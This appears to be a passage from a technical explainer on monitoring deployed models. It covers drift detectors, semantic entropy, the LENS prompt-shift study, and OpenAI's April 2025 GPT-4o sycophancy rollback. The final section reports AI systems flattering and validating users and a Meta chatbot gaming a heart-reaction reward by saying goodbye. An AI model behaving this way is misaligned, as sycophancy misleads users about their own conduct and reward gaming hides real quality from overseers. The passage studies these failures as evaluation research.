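2. **Calibrate.** D3M takes a batch of familiar inputs that it did not train on, draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions and records the highest share of inputs on which any of them disagrees with the deployed model. It repeats this for 1,000 batches.
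3. **Deploy.** D3M computes the same maximum for a batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the result is above, for example, the 90th percentile of the values from familiar batches.

Suppose each batch contains 50 inputs and the 90th percentile of disagreement is 12 inputs. A new batch would set off the alarm if some alternative version disagreed on 15. Even if nothing has changed, about one batch in ten will set off the alarm by chance. The operator can lower that rate by choosing a higher percentile, but will then miss more real problems.

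The calculation needs no labels after training, and the monitoring device does not have to store the training data, which matters when the data are medical records.

Nguyen and colleagues prove two guarantees. When a shift is harmless, the false-alarm rate exceeds the chosen level (10% in the example) by at most a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. When a shift is harmful, D3M detects it with high probability if the batch is large enough. The necessary batch size grows roughly in proportion to

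1 / (ξ − 2ε)²,

where ε is the deployed model's error rate on the old data and ξ is the largest rise in disagreement between it and any alternative that did at least as well on those data. If ξ is 0.3, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.10 halves the bracket from 0.2 to 0.1 and so quadruples the batch size, other things being equal. An inaccurate model is harder to monitor as well as less useful.

The guarantees hold only if the right answer to each input stays the same, which rules out concept shift. The proofs cover only binary classification, and they concern an ideal version of D3M that searches all the alternative models, whereas the practical version samples some of them. Even the ideal version misses harmful shifts when the alternatives can already disagree with the deployed model as much on old inputs as on new ones. The detection rate is then at best on the order of the false-alarm rate, however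 many inputs the operator collects.

Another problem is that the theorems define a harmful shift by a rise in disagreement, not a rise in errors. The deployed model could be right about every unfamiliar input while the alternatives are wrong. To connect the two, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the distribution of inputs has moved by at most κ, meaning that no set of inputs has gained or lost more than κ of the total probability. They show that errors must have risen if disagreement has risen by at least 2(κ + ε). But no real shift can meet this condition, because the inputs on which two models disagree are themselves a set, so their share can rise by at most κ. The claim that D3M responds to lost accuracy and ignores harmless disagreement therefore depends on the experiments.

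In three of them, the model was known to do worse on the new data. These were a heart disease model used at other hospitals, a classifier of small photographs tested on a newly collected set, and a cancer detector tested on tissue images from a different hospital. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm, counting only runs in which it raised one for fewer than 10% of familiar batches.

| Inputs in batch | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue images |
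|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

These are good results, since batches of 200 are easy to collect in most applications. But they somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the settings were chosen partly for how often they detected deterioration, and an operator who has not yet seen the harmful shift cannot choose them that way. Results on small batches also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart disease with 50 inputs.

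Another experiment used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict who would die within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on data from before 2018 and ran it on each later half-year up to 2021. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms while other methods raised more. This is the better evidence that D3M can ignore harmless shifts. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gave it increasing numbers of patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.8% compared with 0.8% in the younger group. D3M and every other method in the comparison detected the resulting fall in performance.

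### Wording, meaning and repeated errors

To apply ATC to a language model, an operator needs a confidence score for each answer and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The operator can get both for mathematics problems with known solutions. Personal advice has no agreed labels even before deployment, so the operator cannot fit the threshold.

The obvious score for a language model's answer is the probability of its text. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to score low whatever their content. For example, an answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of only 12%. Researchers often correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, but this does not account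 for the many ways of wording the same fact.

Suppose a language model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital is Paris", with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The entropy of these answers is −Σ p ln p, or about 1.08. Now suppose the model is asked when an obscure treaty was signed and gives three different years with the same probabilities. The entropy is again 1.08, although the model is certain about the capital and is guessing about the treaty.

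Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, separate the two cases by grouping answers before computing the entropy:

1. The model answers the same question several times, ten in their main experiments.
2. A second language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question. If so, they go into the same group.
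3. The probabilities within each group are added together, and the entropy of the groups is the score. If the probabilities are unavailable, the number of answers in each group will do.

For the capital of France, all the answers fall into one group, and the semantic entropy is 0. For the treaty, it remains 1.08.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic problems and on questions about trivia, general knowledge and biology, using models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The average AUROC, here the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, was 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. A classifier trained on the models' internal states also scored 0.69, and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs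 no training.

The grouping requires judgement, though. When some answers gave the exact date a television service launched and others gave only the year, the method put them in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. For longer texts, such as biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues first had to break the text into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and ask the model those questions.

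Semantic entropy is meant to detect arbitrary errors, where the model's answer changes from one sample to the next. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, all the answers fall into one group and the semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if they were all correct. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured its effect in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counting an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main answer and that answer was wrong. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but 0.36 to 0.54, around or below chance, for self-consistent ones. The low figures follow largely from the definition, because semantic entropy measures variation in meaning and self-consistent errors have none. Token probabilities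 did little better on self-consistent errors, at 0.46 to 0.63.

The inconsistent errors became much rarer in larger models of the Qwen and Llama families, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. The larger Llama 3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. A detector that also used a second model's internal states reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 on such errors, but it had to be trained on labelled answers.

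Concept shift can cause a model to repeat the same error many times. A model trained before an election may name the former president every time it is asked who the president is, with no change in its scores. A second model trained at about the same time would probably give the same answer.

### Estimates for language models on new data

A score that is poor at identifying individual wrong answers may still estimate average accuracy well, because errors in both directions cancel over many answers. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested this kind of estimate on nine open language models with 3 to 20 billion weights. They measured how spread out the token probabilities were at each step of an answer, summarised these measurements in a few statistics, and trained a small classifier to predict from the statistics whether the answer was right. They then estimated accuracy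 by averaging the classifier's predictions over a set of questions.

The evaluation covered ten benchmarks in mathematics and science. After training on one easy and one very hard benchmark, the estimates for the other eight were off by 3 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on the language model. Training on two benchmarks of medium difficulty gave errors of 9 to 19 points. The typical error was 20 to 27 points with one training benchmark and 6 to 16 points with four. The choice of labelled data mattered more than the design of the classifier. Plain ATC applied to the highest entropy in each answer did better overall, with a typical error of 8 points compared with 13 for the more elaborate method.

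These errors are small enough for the estimates to distinguish an easy subject from a hard one, since a model's accuracy can differ widely between school arithmetic and olympiad problems. They are too large for a monitor that needs to detect a five-point drop in accuracy. The models are also small by 2026 standards, and the results varied between them for reasons Memoli Buffa and Del Corro could not explain.

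Larger models' confidence may be a better guide to their performance. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that, on tabular prediction tasks, GPT-4o's average confidence on a task's unlabelled data correlated strongly with its performance on that task. The smaller models in the study performed worse, and their forecasts of their own performance had little relation to the results.

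The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant can also weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that raw models, even small ones, are well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, but that later training and step-by-step reasoning can break this calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), such training made six models more accurate but raised their average calibration error by 13.1%, or 15.8% once the models also used the standard chat format. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found mixed results across eight pairs of models. Calibration was worse after training in five pairs and better in three, with the error roughly halved in two of those three. Operators therefore have to refit a confidence threshold on labelled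 answers for each new version of a model.

Recalibration can reduce the error, at least for questions with definite answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusts a model's confidence using the agreement between its sampled answers. When the adjustment was learned from mathematics problems in some languages and applied to problems in other languages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. The method's mathematical guarantee does not hold under such a shift, so the improvement has only experimental support and may not extend to other shifts.

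The length of the answer makes a large difference. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities with more than 2,000 probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict from a language model's internal workings whether its answer is good. They ranked answers by uncertainty and measured how much the average quality improved as they discarded the most uncertain ones. A score of 1 means the ranking was as good as possible, and 0 means it was no better than chance.

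On short answers from Llama 3.1-8B, one of the best probes scored 0.63 when its training and test questions came from the same dataset. Its score fell to 0.46 when it was trained on a mixture of other datasets, and to 0.35 when those datasets were all for a different task. The plain probability of the answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 in all three cases. On longer answers and summaries, it scored only −0.01 with Llama and −0.10 with Gemma 2-9B. The probes also fell to around 0 on long answers when the data shifted, though they scored up to 0.14 when a language model judged the quality.

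Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also tested their method on open-ended conversation, where answers are long and there are no labels. They used 1,300 turns of conversation from real users' requests in 11 categories. Another language model, GPT-5.4-Mini, marked the answers out of ten, and they predicted each category's average mark from the other ten categories. For four of the nine models, the predictions followed the marks closely, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was clearly different from zero. Success on mathematics did not predict success on conversation. Ministral 3B had a correlation of 0.98 on the benchmarks and −0.22 on conversation.

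Even the four good results concern only how the categories compare with each other. Before computing the correlations, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro subtracted the average for the training categories from each prediction, so the test does not show whether the method would detect a decline in every category at once. They also warn that changing the prompt, the answer format or the sampling settings can alter the entropies without any change in quality, and they recommend retraining the classifier whenever the serving configuration changes. Retraining requires new marks from the judge, and the classifier will reproduce the judge's biases.

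## How user prompts change, and what that does to a language model: the WildChat experiments

Companies that run chatbots rarely publish their users' conversations, so outside researchers who want to know how requests change depend on a few public collections, such as WildChat. Users of WildChat's public website got free access to various OpenAI models in return for agreeing to share their conversations. Each record includes a time, a rough location and a scrambled version of the user's IP address, which researchers use, imperfectly, to identify users. The release with a million conversations covers April 2023 to May 2024. A later one, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025.

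Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used the smaller release to test whether a language model does worse when prompts differ from those it learned from. They call their framework LENS, short for LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift. They kept the first prompt and answer of about 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways:

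- **Time.** They sorted the prompts by date and cut them into 12 equal parts, which they call months.
- **User group.** They grouped users by when they first appeared (early, medium or late) and by how many prompts they sent per day (low, medium or high). Eight of the nine groups had enough data.
- **Place.** They chose nine cities and regions, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

Each of the 192 settings pairs one part of the data for training with a different part for testing. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3 8B) on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, in this case to imitate the answers that OpenAI's models had given. Each training set held 10,000 prompts, except those for places, which held 5,000.

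Every setting compared the model with an oracle, which was the same base model fine-tuned on an equal number of prompts from the same part of the data as the test prompts. Both models answered 100 test prompts that the oracle had not trained on, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the oracle won.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of prompts

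With a traditional model, an operator can compare the distribution of each input at launch with its distribution now. For example, the earlier model that predicts which users will start paying has income as an input. If half the users earned less than $40,000 at launch and only 30% do now, the two cumulative distributions are 20 percentage points apart at $40,000. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest such gap at any income and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce one at least as large. If an alarm based on this test goes off, the operator can tell which input changed, by how much and in which direction.

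A prompt has no such column of numbers. Its length is easy to measure, but a request for a poem and a question about tax can both be 20 words long. LENS relies mainly on MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed to compare machine-written text with human text. It works in four steps:

1. **Embed.** A language model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that similar texts get similar lists. LENS takes the embeddings from the last layer of the model under study.
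2. **Cluster.** An algorithm pools the two sets and groups texts whose embeddings lie close together. The usual number of clusters is a tenth of the number of texts.
3. **Compare frequencies.** The share of each set that falls in each cluster gives two lists of frequencies, P and Q. MAUVE mixes them in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and computes how far P and Q each lie from the mixture. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ P ln(P/R), which is 0 when the two lists match.
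4. **Score.** Each distance becomes a number between 0 and 1 through exp(−c × KL), where c is usually 5. Plotting the two numbers against each other as λ goes from 0 to 1 draws a curve, and the area under it is the score. Identical frequencies give 1. Sets that hardly share a cluster give a score near 0.

If a new kind of request grows from nothing to 15% of the traffic while all other requests keep their relative frequencies, MAUVE drops from 1 to about 0.84. This assumes c = 5 and a clustering that perfectly separates the new requests from the rest.

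A MAUVE score has no unit and depends on the set-up. Pillutla and colleagues recommend using MAUVE for comparisons made under identical settings, not as an absolute measure. They also advise using at least a few thousand texts per set, because smaller samples make the sets look more alike, but LENS used 1,000. Seegmiller and Preum also measured 72 pairs of random samples drawn from all the English prompts. These pairs averaged 0.96, which is roughly the score to expect under their settings when there is no shift.

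| Training and test data differ by | Average MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

All three kinds of prompt shift are clearly larger than chance, and the difference between places is very large. Other measures are less consistent. BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, was 0.57 for random pairs and 0.49 between user groups, a modest difference. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text, was slightly lower between user groups than for random pairs, so an operator who monitored it would have seen no shift there.

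Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts to find out what had changed. Later prompts tended to be longer and to include explicit formatting instructions. Heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly, and prompts from different places showed cultural and linguistic differences. These are impressions from extreme cases, since each pair combined a highly typical training prompt with a highly atypical test prompt. One of the published examples from Paris is in French, although the study was meant to cover only English, so mistakes by the language filter may account for some of the measured distance between places.

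### What a loss rate means

Averaged over all 192 settings, the models lost 73% of their comparisons. In one example from the paper, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on months 0 to 3 was compared with an oracle trained on months 0 to 7, using test prompts from month 7. The model trained on less data lost 53% of the comparisons, tied 15% and won 30%. With 100 prompts, the 23-point gap between losses and wins has a standard error of about 9 points, so the oracle was probably better, but how much better is uncertain.

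The baseline for these loss rates is about 41% rather than zero, because two equally good models would split the decided comparisons evenly, given the share of ties seen over time. The average loss rate over time was 44%, only slightly higher. The oracle won 54% of the comparisons that had a winner.

A loss rate also doesn't measure a fall in accuracy, because it ignores how much worse the losing answer is. A model whose answers are always very slightly worse can lose every comparison, although its users would barely notice. A model that gives useless answers to 10% of requests and matches the oracle on the rest would lose about 10% + 0.9 × 41% = 47% of comparisons. That looks almost harmless beside the 87% for user groups, but an operator should worry far more about this second model than the first.

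The model's loss rate against the oracle comes closer to measuring how often fine-tuning on fresh prompts would improve an answer than to measuring risk. That is useful to know, but it does not show whether the model has deteriorated, because LENS does not compare the quality of its answers to new and old prompts. A model could answer the new prompts better than the old ones and still lose to an oracle trained on the new ones.

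LENS holds the base model, the amount of training data and the training procedure constant, but it also needs to control for which OpenAI model wrote the answers in the training data, and it does not. If later answers came from better chatbots, a model trained on them would improve even if users' prompts had stayed the same. This matters most when comparing across time, because the oracle always has the more recent data. Better answers could explain part or all of the small gap between losses and wins.

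Differences in the quality of the chatbots' answers cannot explain most of the loss between user groups or places. The study compares each pair of groups twice, testing once on each group's prompts. If the chatbots had given late adopters better answers, a model trained on those answers should also beat the oracle, the model trained on the tested group's own prompts, when tested on early adopters' prompts. One loss rate would then be high and the other low. But the loss rates hardly vary, with a standard deviation of 4 points across the user-group settings and 5 across places, and the oracle nearly always won whichever group was tested.

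But that result is almost too one-sided. In the comparisons over time, where the two models were close to equal, each won around 40%. So if a model trained in Paris were as good as the oracle on a tenth of the prompts from Michigan, it should win about 4% of comparisons. The average win rate between places was 1%. Taken at face value, a model trained on one place's prompts answers nearly every request from another place worse than the oracle does, even the most ordinary ones.

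Near-copies may be part of the reason. Seegmiller and Preum removed duplicates and kept the test prompts out of the oracle's training data, but they don't describe removing other prompts by the same people. A heavy user's template, with a few words changed, could appear in both the training and test data. This would help the oracle with some repeated tasks, but not all. It would have been useful to train two models on random samples and see how often each won. LENS used random pairs to calibrate MAUVE but reports no loss rates for them.

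GPT-4o judged the answers, and language models make systematic errors as judges, such as favouring the answer in a particular position. GPT-4o was instructed to avoid this, but the paper does not report the order in which the answers appeared. If the order followed the same rule throughout, a preference for one position cannot explain the 88% against 1% result, because GPT-4o's verdicts were split almost evenly in the comparison over time, at 44% against 37%. Such a preference could explain much of that smaller gap.

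Finally, the experiments used small models with narrow training. An operator would seldom fine-tune a model on 5,000 prompts from one city and then offer it to users in another. Going from 7 to 14 billion weights did not reduce the losses, but today's leading models are far larger, and their developers train them on much more varied requests. Seegmiller and Preum present the problem as most pressing for smaller models with a dedicated user base, such as those in customer service.

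### How closely measured shift tracked loss

MAUVE is not a good warning of poor answers in these comparisons, because lower scores do not reliably go with higher loss rates. From user groups to places, MAUVE falls from 0.61 to 0.05, but the loss rate only rises from 87% to 88%. The settings that differ by time have a larger measured shift than the user groups but half the loss rate.

The design of the oracle accounts for some of this. In the month 7 example, the oracle's training prompts were a random sample from eight months. About half came from months 0 to 3, the same period as the training prompts of the model it was compared with, and only an eighth came from month 7. In the comparisons between user groups, all of the oracle's training prompts came from the group being tested. The oracle's training data therefore gave it less of an advantage in the comparison over time, so comparisons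 with equal MAUVE scores are not necessarily equivalent.

Shift and loss rate appear more closely related within each kind of shift. As the gap between training and test months grew, average MAUVE fell and the loss rate rose. Prompts from California and Tokyo were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California's instead of the usual 88%. Seegmiller and Preum describe shift and loss as frequently correlated, but they give no correlation coefficient. The trend over time is also weak evidence that the shift in prompts caused the higher loss rate, since the chatbots that wrote the answers may have changed over the same months.

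The California example also shows why an operator cannot convert a MAUVE score into an expected loss. California's score of 0.54 equals the average score for shifts over time, where models lost 44%.

### Templates and newcomers

The distribution of prompts can change a great deal even if most users change nothing. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) looked for templates in WildChat-4.8M, counting a conversation as templated if it shared its first 500 characters with at least 99 others. They found 774 templates, which make up 39% of the dataset. The ten most common account for over 15% of the dataset. The largest, with about 200,000 conversations, has the model play a character in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. Others are for sorting job advertisements, labelling financial text or translating recipes. These look like requests that programs send automatically.

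Nine of the ten largest templates appear in bursts after September 2024. The data used in LENS had ended by then, so the 39% does not describe the LENS experiments. The exception, a long instruction to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, makes up 4.6% of WildChat-4.8M. Seegmiller and Preum give a prompt of this kind as an example of how requests changed between month 4 and month 9. They suggest such changes may show that users expect more as they become familiar with chatbots, but the spread of a popular template is a simpler explanation for this example. Midjourney requests form their own cluster in the conversation map of *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs.

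If new templates went from nothing to 39% of traffic and everyone else's requests did not change, the MAUVE score would fall to about 0.43 under the same ideal conditions as before, which is lower than the average over time in LENS. Limiting how much each user can contribute might not help, because the number of distinct IP addresses in WildChat-4.8M also jumped during the bursts. Removing the templates cut the traffic spikes by more than half but still left an unusually large number of conversations, probably because the 500-character rule misses other automated requests.

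Hicke and Tomlinson also studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, where accounts and cookies identify users more reliably. Between April and September 2024, the share of conversations in which users looked up simple facts fell from 62% to 49%, and the share in which they asked for text to be written rose from 6% to 12%. The average sentence in users' messages became about 1.5 times as long. Most of the overall change came from newcomers with different habits, rather than from existing users learning to use the tool. When Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 individual users, sentence length grew by only 6–10%, and few of the users changed what they asked for.

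An operator who re-tests a model on requests from a fixed panel of long-standing users would therefore miss most of such a change, and forecasts of misbehaviour based on past conversations can go out of date for the same reason. The figures may not carry over to other chatbots. WildChat's users resemble the most active Copilot users more than the occasional ones, and the two datasets sometimes moved in opposite directions. For instance, conversations that gathered information for a larger task became more common in Copilot but less common in WildChat.

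### What an alarm based on embeddings can tell an operator

An embedding alarm can detect when the mix of prompts has changed by more than chance. The operator compares random samples of old traffic with each other, as Seegmiller and Preum did, and sets the alarm to go off when new traffic scores well below that baseline. Reading a few dozen prompts from each of the clusters that grew most will then usually reveal whether the cause is a new group of customers or one program repeatedly sending the same template.

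Drift detection can also show that a test set no longer resembles real use. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft whose engineers are not allowed to read users' prompts. The system compares 21 named properties of the prompts, such as the user's intent, the tone, the language and the output format, rather than embeddings. A language model assigns most of these labels inside the protected environment. The system then compares the frequencies for each property and combines the results into a score, where 1 means identical and 0 means no closer than a random reshuffle.

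Microsoft's hand-made test set for creating Excel files scored only 0.28 when compared with a week of real traffic in April 2026. A synthetic set, built to have the same mix of properties as the traffic, scored 0.92. A language model gave the product an average accuracy mark of 3.71 out of 5 on the synthetic set, compared with 4.29 on the hand-made one. The product had not changed, so the hand-made set had probably overstated its accuracy, although the synthetic prompts could also be harder for reasons unrelated to the mix.

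Named properties restore some of the clarity of the income example, because an operator can understand a change in tone or output format. But they can only reveal changes in what the designers thought to include, and they reveal little about quality. Levit and colleagues tested which properties helped predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and only seven had a stable relationship with the ratings. Even the most informative one removed no more than about 2.5% of the uncertainty about the rating.

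No alarm based only on inputs can show whether a model's answers have become worse. In LENS, the loss rate was the same under a moderate shift between user groups as under an extreme shift between places. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of input-only tests for tabular data in *When to Trust a PFN*.

The alarm also weights a change by its volume, not by the harm it does. Suppose a news story leads people to ask about a drug they had never mentioned, these questions reach 1% of traffic, and the model answers them all wrongly. In the same idealised calculation, MAUVE falls by about 0.001. MAUVE scores for random pairs of samples in LENS had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the drop would be indistinguishable from random variation.

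A fall in MAUVE gives an operator reason to collect labels, but it can't replace them. Grading a few hundred answers from the clusters that grew would show whether the model handles the new requests well. The operator also needs to grade a smaller random sample from the rest of the traffic, in case the right answers to familiar requests have changed.

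## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval as a measure of quality

The cheapest way to label a language model's answers is to let users rate them. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used it each week in spring 2025. Even if users rated only one answer in a thousand, OpenAI would collect far more ratings than it could hire people to write.

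In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on user ratings, and a trial with live users had gone well. Three days after completing the release, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic.

### From the trial to the rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the more detailed of the company's two reports on the incident. To make an update, engineers first train the model to imitate good answers. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score those answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

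The finished candidate then goes through offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, as well as safety tests. Staff who know how the model should behave also talk to it, which OpenAI calls a vibe check. The last step is an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while the others keep the old one. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

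The offline evaluations of the April candidate generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impression against the favourable results, and it released the update on the basis of those results.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report a more specific objection. The candidate, known internally as HH, had done best of a handful of versions in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too inclined to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. According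 to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss the problem.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell someone it was proud of them for coming off their medication. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery and started restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

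Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's report, writes that the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over testers' "vibe checks". The testers were right this time, but OpenAI does not report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight their unease deserved.

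An A/B test also compares a new version only with the old one, so it doesn't reveal a fault that both share, however serious. On 27 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these updates included the March version, to which the company was about to return.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory from past conversations, and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a model designer at the company who said the update had also launched with a system message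 that had unintended effects. OpenAI has not published results for versions with one of these changes removed, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

### The same ratings in training and in the trial

OpenAI used the thumbs ratings both as a training reward and as a metric to help decide whether the model's behaviour was good enough for release. If users give more thumbs-up to flattery, the reward encourages the model to flatter, and the flattery then counts as an improvement on the metric. Removing the ratings from training would not have fixed the metric, because a model that became sycophantic for other reasons would still have scored well.

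Meta deliberately tested something similar. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's message would receive a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They used this prediction as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot.

| | No Love reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
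|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart when they close a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to have one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to gibberish and several times in a row. With a million prompts per version and a normal rate of 0.1%, the 28% rise means roughly 1,280 reactions instead of 1,000, a difference of about six standard errors. More data would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading conversations and checking separate scores. They recommend using predicted Love reactions to approve releases only in combination with other checks.

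### Faults that users like

User ratings are useful evidence about a fault if the fault makes people less satisfied, as when a program crashes or a summary leaves out half the document. They are a poor way to detect flattery, because people enjoy it, which is part of what makes it a fault.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how people rated sycophantic answers and how the answers affected them, in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read an AI's response to an invented conflict in which other people had judged the user to be in the wrong. In the other, they chatted with an AI about a real conflict of their own. In both, the AI either endorsed the user's actions or did not. Participants rated the endorsing answers 9% higher in quality in both experiments. The endorsing answers also made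 them more convinced that they were in the right (by 62% in the invented conflicts and 25% in the real ones) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 28% and 10%). An operator who saw only the ratings would have chosen the endorsing version, even though it gave worse advice.

Suppose that 20% of the rated conversations are requests for personal advice, and that an old model gets a thumbs-up in 70% of rated conversations of every kind. A new model gives slightly worse answers to technical and factual questions, where approval drops to 69%, and flatters people who want advice, where approval rises to 80%. Overall approval is then

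0.80 × 69% + 0.20 × 80% = 71.2%.

The new model wins the A/B test even though it is worse at everything. If only 5% of the conversations had been about personal advice, its approval would have been 0.95 × 69% + 0.05 × 80% = 69.6%, and it would have lost.

The use of ChatGPT was changing in this way. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that people had started to use it for "deeply personal advice", which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. OpenAI had not made such advice a primary focus and had not adapted its release tests to the change. The mix of inputs had shifted towards requests for which approval is a poor guide to quality, so the metric had become less reliable although nobody had altered it.

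OpenAI first responded by promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Time can help people reconsider. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), which asked users about the same answers again later, one participant said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of the model's overly affirming manner. But longer-term measures can fail in the same way as immediate ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 participants. Given a choice of styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic AI because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. After three weeks, users of the sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to turn to it for personal advice as to close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social lives. A count of returning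 users would have recorded this outcome as a success. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback but still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

Ratings of Claude suggest that users mark an answer down for harm only once they have noticed the harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for conversations that might lead people to believe something false, or to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to the AI. These conversations had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings, even when the transcript showed that the person had adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when people had acted on the AI's advice or judgement against their own values, and many of those transcripts contained expressions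 of regret. The comparison is observational, so it doesn't show how the same people would have rated a different answer.

A dedicated test can detect sycophancy even when users don't notice it. OpenAI began adding such tests to its release process after the rollback, while Anthropic had developed one in 2022. However, each test covers only the kinds of flattery its designers thought of. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that two established benchmarks rank the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly tests whether a model gives in to a user's factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which covers social situations.

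### Who presses the button

Ratings also come from an unrepresentative sample, since most answers never get a rating and unhappy users are more likely to give one. This would be a problem even if people judged quality perfectly.

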